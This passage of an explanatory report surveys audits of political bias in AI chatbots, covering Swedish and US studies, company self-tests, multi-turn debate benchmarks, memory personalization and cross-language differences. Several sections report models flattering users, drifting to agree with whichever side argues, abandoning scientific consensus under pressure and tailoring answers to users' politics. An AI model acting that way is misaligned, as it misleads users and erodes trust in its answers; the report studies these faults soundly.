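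To calculate a model's position on a proposition, the researchers scored the five steps as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 and averaged them over the tasks. For example, when Grok 4.3 received neutral requests about introducing a third legal gender, it wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. Its position was

$$\frac{2(11)+1(1)+0(25)-1(17)-2(20)}{74}=-0.46$$

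The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also further to the right on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

Most of the texts by OpenAI's model were neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions, whereas most of Grok's were one-sided and supportive on 50.

The researchers also measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. The Social Democrats were the party nearest to each of the six models, although Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarizes this as no clear preference for any party.

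One reason to be careful with the "middle-ground" description is the wording of the neutral prompts. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites agreement. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any of the 107 propositions, although the list includes leaving the EU and leaving NATO. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), a conservative demand. They may have been going along with the request. Grok's difference from the others is more convincing, because all six models received the same prompts and Grok moved in the conservative direction on both propositions.

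The distance measure is the other reason. The parties' positions are −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be one step from a party that agrees or disagrees and two steps from a party that does so completely. It would therefore look closest to the party with the mildest answers, which may not be the one in the political centre. OpenAI's model comes fairly close to this case because it wrote many neutral texts.

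### Why the two audits disagree about ChatGPT

The table compares the five companies that appear in both studies. The studies tested the same versions of the DeepSeek and Grok models, but different versions of the other companies' models.

| Company | Left-only answers in 30 words (US questions) | Propositions with mostly neutral texts (Sweden, of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 |
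| Anthropic | 43% | 31 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 43 |

The results clearly differ only for OpenAI. Length probably explains much of the difference, since the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), enough for several hundred words. In the blogger's rerun, GPT-5.5 covered both sides in 81.1% of its answers after the system prompt and the fringe questions were removed. This is close to the Swedish result, where OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on 72% of propositions.

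The two studies also count different things. The Post's reporter looked for left-leaning and right-leaning positions, while the Swedish judge assessed whether a text supported or opposed the proposition. The Swedish study's neutral category includes texts that are merely descriptive or unclear. A text that explains a wealth tax and leans slightly toward it could easily count as neutral there, and the blogger's rescoring suggests that GPT-5.5 writes many texts with a slight lean.

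Both results can be right, because OpenAI's model tends to side with the left when its answers must be very short and to describe both sides when they can be longer. The tests also differed in country, language and possibly model version, and nobody has varied these separately to measure each one's effect.

### Grading matched requests

Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests on 150 topics, almost all from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each pair by comparing the depth, engagement and strength of evidence of the two answers. In November 2025, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives newer scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because so many models score close to the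 maximum, the test can identify a poor performer such as Llama 4 but is little help in deciding which of the best models is the most even-handed.

The judge separately scored whether each answer acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore score very high on even-handedness even though most of its answers don't mention opposing views.

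A concession in only one of two opposing essays can affect an audit's verdict. Suppose a tester asks a model for a persuasive essay in favour of a 5% rent cap and another against it. The model writes four well-supported paragraphs for each, but ends only the essay against the cap with a short concession, which says that some current tenants would face higher rents.

Anthropic's judge would probably rate this pair even-handed, because the help and the evidence are about equal. The Post's method would mark the essay for the cap as left-only and the essay against it as containing both sides. Half the answers would then be left-only and none right-only, which would look like a lean to the left. On the Swedish scale, the essays would score +2 and −1, for an average of +0.5 in favour of the cap. The essays are the same in each case, but Anthropic's method measures how well the model served each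 requester, while the other two measure which side a reader of both essays would hear more from.

OpenAI's test of October 2025 varies the tone of the question instead. It uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions on immigration range from a liberal one about "racist border militarization" to a conservative one that describes the country as being invaded. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

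Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, especially if they were liberal rather than conservative. A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret in practice because even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, and the company published no scores for its competitors' models.

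### Testing models as voting advisers

In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark asked several leading models to take positions on statements from the country's 2022 and 2026 candidate tests, which match voters with candidates. The models came from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers placed the answers on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) gives their conclusion in its title.

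This is rather indirect evidence about advice, because the test measures a model's own positions, and a model with left-wing positions could still match a conservative voter with the candidate best suited to them. In the Swiss referendum study, positions on a voting advice application also did not carry over to actual ballots. A more direct test would be to describe many voters whose best match is already known, ask the assistant whom each should vote for, and check whether its mistakes favour one party.

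### Arguing with the model

All the audits so far score a single reply. Nogueira and colleagues built LLM-BIAS-BENCH to test models in five-turn conversations. It covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion and the death penalty to vaccines and pension reform. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays a user who supports a claim, opposes it or is undecided. This user repeatedly asks for the model's opinion in the direct version and argues without ever asking for it in the debate version. An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-397B, classifies the last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing.

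The researchers call a model sycophantic on a topic if it ends up agreeing with the supporter and disagreeing with the opponent. Across 13 models, the median rate of sycophancy was 50% of topics in the direct version and 79% in the debate version. The paper's summary says debate produces two to three times as much sycophancy, but the ratio of these medians is about 1.6.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which covered both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, went from 21% to 87%. The topics and the language were different, but a balanced first reply does not guarantee that a model will stay balanced once the user starts to argue.

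Two models were less sycophantic than the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on 5% of topics in the direct version and 8% in the debate version, and Kimi K2 on 32% and 24%. Nogueira and colleagues take this as a sign that sycophancy depends on training choices, which is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it.

The researchers judged every turn in a sample of conversations. In the direct version, the share of replies matching the user's side rose gradually from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth. In debates, it rose from 41% to 78%.

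Verdicts on single topics are noisy. When the researchers reran 148 conversations with identical settings, only 79% got the same verdict. Averages over all topics are more reliable. The debate version also requires the judge to decide when a polite concession becomes agreement. A model can reasonably concede that a user has made a good point, but the three-user design detects a real fault when the model ends up endorsing two opposite claims. However, few real users are likely to press an argument as steadily as the simulated one.

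### Errors of LLM judges

Most of these audits use a language model to score the answers, and that model may itself be slanted. Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles by their politics and found that the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models also recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A scoring model with these tendencies would rate balanced answers as left-leaning and miss a strong lean to the right.

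Researchers usually check a judge by comparing it with other judges. In LLM-BIAS-BENCH, four models gave the same verdict on 70% of a sample of conversations. Grok gave neutral verdicts 21% of the time, compared with 10–13% for the others. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers are comparable in substance and presentation.

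High agreement between models is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Sakhawat's results suggest that many of them do. Comparison with people's judgments is a better check. The Post's automated labels did well on this check, though deciding whether an argument appears is easier than deciding whether two essays are equally good. Bruinsma and colleagues prepared 540 texts for two human coders but had not completed the comparison when they published their results.

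### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in the result of their own test. Each company chose the topics, the definition of bias, the judge and what to publish. Each also trains its models toward the standard its test measures, so a good score partly shows that the model has learned the company's rules. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking as the judge, although it was also one of the models being graded. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that calls for balance on political topics, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so this setup may have favoured Claude.

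Anthropic addresses these concerns better than OpenAI does. It published its prompts and its instructions to the judge, so anyone can rerun the test, and its own table puts Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude. It also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two judges' scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86. With only six models, though, one very low scorer like Llama 4 can account for much of that correlation. The company says it is working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations. OpenAI's post includes only sample questions and a simplified version of the instructions, which is not enough to repeat its test.

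Outside testers can also have ties to the companies whose models they test. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, and most of Nogueira's team works for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the 13 models in LLM-BIAS-BENCH. Neither company seems to have benefited from these ties. OpenAI's model had the most skewed answers in the Post's test, and Maritaca's larger model, Sabiá-4, was sycophantic on 92% of topics in debates.

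### Balance and settled facts

A more basic objection is that a balanced answer can be inaccurate. The Decoder notes that on some of the Post's topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. The blogger gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it. An assistant that cites this evidence today may be marked as making a left-leaning argument, although only the party's position has changed.

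Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve tradeoffs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that members of both parties saw a slant. The first argument is strong for the death penalty, which two people can disagree about even when they agree on every fact, but weaker for tariffs, where part of the dispute is about their effects on prices and jobs.

The natural solution is to treat the factual and value parts of a question differently. An assistant can state what the evidence shows about a tariff's effect on prices, then present the competing views on whether protecting an industry is worth the cost. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude are close to this. Under them, Claude should give several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and be accurate on every topic. But Anthropic's test does not fully follow these guidelines. The judge checks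 whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence, so a model that honestly reports weaker evidence for one side could lose points.

LLM-BIAS-BENCH handles the problem better by separating questions of values from six scientific topics, such as evolution and homeopathy, where a neutral verdict is a fault. Most models defended the scientific consensus when users asked for their opinion, but several abandoned it in debates with a user who opposed it.

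Balance can also be questionable on moral issues. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory, saying that it could strengthen the US economy. Such an answer scores better under the Post's method. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the newspaper that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Hall, who favours more neutral models, also accepts that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems.

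### US rules on neutral AI

The US government has nevertheless made neutrality a condition of its own purchases. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). The order does not apply to assistants that companies offer to the public.

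The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies must also try to update existing contracts to require compliance.

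The rules are milder than the order's title suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the rules ban no particular model and mainly require vendors to disclose how a model is built, trained and modified. National security systems are exempt, but OMB encourages them to comply, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

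The rules were still in force in the autumn of 2026, and agencies were still implementing them. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implemented them for that department in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had sent its own guidance to acquisition leaders. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

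In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that the administration has not yet said what counts as ideological bias or how to measure it, and has given no guidance on keeping the mandate from becoming censorship. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. Because different methods give such different results, a vendor that can choose its own test will presumably choose one on which its model does well. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's own test, while the next version, Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post.

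## Audits in users' own accounts

Most of the audits described so far questioned a model through an API, but voters use a product. Companies point to this difference when an audit makes them look bad. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes Meta's response to a test of Llama 2. Meta objected that Llama 2 is for developers, and that its public assistant, Meta AI, mostly answered the same prompts by referring users to state election authorities. To learn what users see, researchers have to test the product, ideally in the accounts of people who already use it.

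### What the bare model lacks

Besides hidden instructions, web search and memory, the model inside ChatGPT can often use the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. It has access to these even with memory off, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which reports a Princeton University field audit. A question about rent caps could therefore get different answers in Boston and Houston.

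Web search matters most for current politics. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so the model has to get information about the candidates, the polls and the latest news from web pages. An audit run without search cannot detect a slant that comes from the choice of pages.

Users also have less control over memory than they might expect. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people. In one example, ChatGPT saved "User prefers work-life balance" after a user mentioned this preference without asking it to remember anything. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the system had created 96% of the entries on its own, and 28% contained what EU privacy law treats as sensitive personal data, which includes political opinions.

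### How far the product differs from the model

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT with its API versions and found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, even though they used the versions that OpenAI provides specifically for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. All the app conversations were temporary chats, so memory does not explain the gap. Results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

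In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the web interface, five times each and with memory off. Across nine standard tests, the web interfaces scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs and answered less consistently. One test presents personal conflicts in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times 28.4 points more often in the web interface than through the API, so an API test would have badly underestimated its sycophancy there.

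When the researchers copied publicly circulating versions of the product's system prompt into API requests, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Some of the gap may come from companies running a slightly different model in the product, which outsiders cannot check. Neither study measured political slant, but together they suggest that a model's political score may not carry over to the assistant.

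### The Princeton field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project tested real accounts in the last four days before the US midterms, from October 31 to November 3, 2026. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers never shared with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions from their own accounts and recorded the replies.

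Some questions were about the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

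Each user is compared with themselves, so differences between users in state, name or subscription cannot produce the effect. A judge's slant should mostly cancel out too, because a judge that rates everything half a point too far left does so in both settings.

The audit needs two answers from each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose the judges rate one user's answers 0 and +1 with memory on, and −2 and −1 with memory off. The four possible pairs of one answer with memory on and one with it off have gaps of 2, 1, 3 and 2 points, which average 2. The two answers with memory on differ by 1 point, as do the two with memory off. This 1 point is chance variation, and subtracting it leaves a memory effect of 2 − 1 = 1 point. With only one answer per setting, the researchers might have compared +1 with −2 and been unable to tell how much of the 3-point gap was chance.

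The average memory effect in the audit was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The SD describes the spread of slant among answers. The audit did not measure how far users' opinions moved.

Since this calculation ignores direction, the researchers also checked which side the answers moved toward. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. The evidence for this is weaker. If memory had no such effect, chance would produce a shift this large less than 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the first result.

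The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasize. The measurable differences in form were small. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the finding that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

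The project's summary says that personalized responses "contain more partisan slant", but the 0.12 figure shows only that memory changes the slant, and a change can also make an answer more neutral. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Both answers moved toward the user's party, but only the Democrat's became more slanted.

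The researchers call these figures preliminary, and the sample is small and limited to people willing to install the extension. Even if the figures hold up, they do not show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's party. Democrats and Republicans differ in their jobs, hobbies and worries, and a memory of any of these could change an answer. Switching memory off also leaves the user's name and location in place, so the audit may miss part of the effect of personalization.

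### Simulated users

Simulating users lets researchers control exactly who is asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play people with various political views and talk with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the assistants adapted their answers to it. In 60–90% of conversations, the assistants converged toward the user's initial view. They also recommended different news sources to the two political sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

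These effects look much larger than those in the Princeton study. The two studies measured different things, but the use of simulated users probably also explains some of the difference. The simulated users revealed their views over several turns, and the effects were strongest for the most extreme users. The Princeton questions were mostly neutral, and ChatGPT could draw only on its memories of users who may rarely have discussed politics with it.

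In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave up more realism for scale. Their MIT-led team wrote 573 questions about the 2024 presidential election, each in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They put these to 12 models, mostly every day, from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the project collected over 16 million answers.

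In Cen and colleagues' initial analysis, all the models changed their answers in response to the user's stated identity, Gemini models most and GPT models least. This result doesn't show which party benefited. The team also acknowledges that people do not usually introduce themselves this way. One such sentence can change a model's answers substantially, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with questionnaires.

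The team considered testing chatbots directly but used APIs instead. Most products strictly limited the number of questions, and past chats could affect later answers, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day. They gave three of the models access to Google Search to imitate a product.

The daily record revealed sudden changes in the models' behaviour, some without any announced update. A four-day audit would miss these changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that nobody can collect the answers later. MIT researchers also studied chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms, but Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they consider it too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias.

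Researchers can also plant political views in the memory of a new account. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found this hard to do. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated four political statements up to ten times. It saved support for abortion rights only after eight prompts of discussion, and saved nothing after 11 prompts in favour of gun rights. Once the memories were planted, ChatGPT's answers to new questions followed the planted politics, mentioning "economy" more to the Republican persona and "democracy" more to the Democratic one, for example. But the study used only one account for each persona's memory, and few real users have a memory made up of four political opinions.

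How closely a simulation matches real accounts depends on how it represents the user. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people paste the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without any user context and 35% of the time in real accounts. The researchers then tried to reproduce the variety of the real accounts' answers through the API. Adding other people's chat histories produced too little variety, and adding short user profiles tended to produce too much. None of the prompts were about party politics, but a simulated political audit could also understate or overstate how much answers vary between users.

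| Study | Realism | Control | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Real accounts and memories, but the researchers' questions | Same user with memory on and off; researchers cannot assign users' politics | Exposes answers that may contain personal details |
| *AI Pandering* | Views emerge in conversation, but the users are invented | Researchers choose each user's views | The simulated users have no private data |
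| Cen and colleagues | Models without the product; users state their identity in one sentence | Same questions for months, with only the added wording changed | No user accounts involved |

Using real accounts poses a considerable privacy risk. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found health disclosures in 21% of the ChatGPT conversation logs it examined and 41% of the memory entries. The Princeton researchers let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, and also ran software to remove sensitive information. These precautions are necessary, but they might hide some of the effect, because memory is most visible in the most personal passages.

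### Slant toward each user's own side

An assistant can slant its answers to everyone and still have no slant on average. Let $D$ be the average rating of the answers that Democrats receive and $R$ the average for Republicans, on Princeton's scale. With equal numbers of each, the slant splits into two parts:

$$\text{shared slant}=\frac{R+D}{2}\qquad\text{own-side slant}=\frac{R-D}{2}$$

If Democrats and Republicans both get answers rated −1, the shared slant is −1 and the own-side slant is 0. If Democrats get −1 and Republicans get +1, the shared slant is 0 and the own-side slant is 1. An assistant can also have both slants. If Democrats get −1.5 and Republicans get −0.5, the shared slant is −1 and the own-side slant is 0.5. In that case, personalization makes answers more neutral for Republicans and more slanted for Democrats, as in the examples from Ohio and Michigan.

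An API audit that gives the model no information about the user can measure shared slant but not own-side slant. The Princeton comparison can't measure shared slant, because the subtraction cancels any lean that is present both with and without memory. The 0.10 SD result is therefore compatible with ChatGPT leaning left, leaning right or being neutral overall.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, shows that average scores can obscure how a model responds to different users. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models, through APIs or on local computers, and randomly assigned the user's political views. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved toward the user's view, while Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with nearly all users. Audits usually score a refusal at the midpoint, so both models could average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.8 took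 a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, which an average that excludes refusals would not show either. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six models held the same position regardless of the user's views.

The two kinds of slant could also influence users differently. A slant shared across users could move a whole population's average opinion, whereas a slant toward each user's own side would mainly push the two sides apart. Correcting an assistant's average lean would not prevent the latter. Sarah Cen suggested to Kulp that assistants start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape what follows. This would reduce the role of stored memories, but the assistant could still adapt to what the user says next.

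## Asking the same question in different languages

Even without memory, an assistant gets a clue about each user from the language of their message. Researchers test whether this clue affects the answers by asking the same model the same question in several languages and comparing the responses. The main difficulty is that translation can change a question's meaning. "Liberal" suggests the left in American English, but the matching word in much of Europe suggests free markets. If a model answers the two versions differently, the cause may be this difference in meaning rather than a change in the model's political leaning.

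### Checking the translations

A common way to check a translation is back-translation, in which a second program translates the phrase back into the original language. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found in *Clash of Languages* that this check can be too strict for short phrases. One program recovered the exact English original 46% of the time and another 63%, but many of the mismatches were harmless, such as a Spanish phrase for "supporting" that came back as "in favor of".

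Translating the answers can also introduce errors. Alali and colleagues asked about the Aegean islands dispute in Turkish and Greek, then translated the replies into English before classifying them. A mistake in translation or classification could look like a change of stance.

A stronger check is to repeat the study with a second, independent translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. They used the test's official versions first and then new ones from the translation program DeepL, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish items differently. With the official versions, 13 of the 30 differences between languages were robust, meaning they did not depend on a few items. Twelve of those kept their direction and stayed robust with the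 new translations. Smaller differences were less dependable, and four changed direction. Translation therefore does not explain the main differences, at least in these three languages.

The language also changed which models looked further left. Of the ten pairs among the five models, four or five switched order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English ranking predicted the others little better than chance. Some of the models were nearly tied, so small changes in score could switch their order, but an English audit is still a weak basis for ranking models in other languages.

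### Placing a neutral text between two sides

Amayuelas and colleagues studied written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. They asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages, including Greek, Thai and Swahili. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in reply to a neutral request, for a total of about 74,000 texts.

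They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Within each cell, a simple classifier learned to tell the embeddings of the ten texts in favour from those of the ten against. It then estimated the probability $p$ that each neutral text belonged with the texts in favour, and gave it the score

$$s = 2p-1$$

A text halfway between the two sides has $p=0.5$ and scores 0, while one with $p=0.6$ scores +0.2. The researchers scored the texts this way with three embedding programs, then standardized and averaged the scores. The average for a cell is its "neutral point".

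This method needs no outside definition of left and right and no translation of the answers. The drawback is that each language has its own scale. If a model writes a weaker case against immigration in Thai than in English, its neutral Thai text may score differently from a neutral English text with the same content. Some of the positions are also odd. The case against public transport, for example, is a case against "urban mobility", which hardly anyone opposes.

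Three people rated neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek or Russian without seeing the scores. Their ratings of individual texts correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the ratings of the two people who rated English texts correlated with each other at 0.64. For topic averages, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.77. The measure is therefore reasonable for averages but poor for single texts.

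### How much of the variation comes from language

The researchers then split the variation in neutral points among language, topic and model. Suppose two models write about rent caps and tariffs in English and Spanish, and their neutral points, averaged over several prompts, are as follows on an invented scale.

| | Rent caps | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, English | +4 | −2 |
| Model A, Spanish | −2 | +4 |
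| Model B, English | +2 | −4 |
| Model B, Spanish | −4 | +2 |

Switching the language moves every score by 6 points, and switching the model moves it by 2. Each score is therefore 3 points from the middle because of language and 1 because of the model. Variance uses squared distances, so these count as 9 and 1, and language accounts for 90% of the systematic variation. Neither language produces an overall lean, because the English and Spanish scores each average zero. The language effect comes entirely from its combination with topic, which statisticians call an interaction.

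These scores are averages, and the scores of single texts vary much more. If the +4 came from two prompts that scored −5 and +13, and the other cells varied as much, differences between prompts would add 9² = 81 to the variance. The total would be 91, and language would account for 9, or about 10%.

The real results look similar.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
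|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences within a cell | – | 88.0% |

Language accounts for about five times as much variance as the choice of model, but both account for far less than the prompt. The standard deviation is 0.27 for language and 0.94 for differences within a cell, so differences within a cell typically shift a single text's score about three and a half times as far. The ten prompts in a cell differed in genre and subtopic as well as in wording. Removing the randomness from the models' output barely changed the shares of variance, which suggests that the prompts cause most of the variation within a cell, although some of it may be noise in the scoring.

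A user who compares one English answer with one Thai answer would learn almost nothing about how an assistant's answers differ between the two languages. Over millions of users, however, differences in wording largely average out, leaving any difference between languages.

As in the invented example, most of the effect of language depended on the topic. On public transport, the neutral point in Chinese was 1.2 standardized units closer to the side in favour than in Portuguese. On immigration, the neutral point in Portuguese was closer to that side by about 0.6 units. The widest gap, 1.67 units, was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. No language was consistently more conservative, so a developer could not correct the problem with one adjustment per language.

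*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tested agreement with statements from voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, it found negligible overall differences between the languages and significant ones on only a few issues, such as environmental protection. The overall differences may be small because opposite shifts on different issues cancel out. The similarity of the five languages is a less convincing explanation, because English and French were almost a full unit apart on immigration in *Clash of Languages*.

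### One set of translations for every model

The language pattern was much the same in all 11 models. The average pattern of any ten correlated with that of the remaining one at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. This may be because the models learned from similar text in each language, but a bad translation would also produce a shared pattern, since every model received the same translated phrases.

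Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts once, as 1,770 short phrases. Another model gave 89% of the translations its top mark for equivalence, and two kinds of automatic check both flagged 124. Of these, 94 were words that set the side a text should take, such as "supporting" or "questioning". Errors in these words are serious because they could change the texts that define the two ends of the line. Human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged phrases when the paper came out.

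To estimate how much word choice matters, Amayuelas and colleagues compared neutral texts whose prompts used different synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, changing the language by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. To explain the language effect, a different translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a synonym does. That is possible, since the comparison did not vary the topic names or the words that set a side. Levy Yeyati's result makes it less likely, but only a second translation into all the languages would settle the question.

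The team also had an LLM judge compare the texts for and against each position. It found unequal help in 14.5% of pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. The help nearly always favoured the named position, such as "environmental policies", and all 11 models showed this bias. The rate is uncertain because a different judge found unequal help in only about 3% of a smaller sample.

### Swiss ballots in four languages

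Switzerland publishes official information on each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. So Barmettler could ask models to vote on the same 48 proposals in four languages without translating them himself. The table shows how often each model gave the same vote in every language it answered in.

| Model | Same vote in all languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% |
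| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% |
| Command A | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% |

Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages. Llama voted yes on 94% of proposals in Italian and on 54–65% in the other languages. Mistral voted yes on 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. When a model approves nearly every proposal in one language, this probably reflects a tendency to answer yes in that language rather than a different political programme.

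GPT-5.4's consistency may be less impressive than it looks, because the model may have memorized the actual results, in which case it would give the same answer in any language. The same doubt applies to Claude, whose German votes matched 95.8% of the results.

### Territory, war and history

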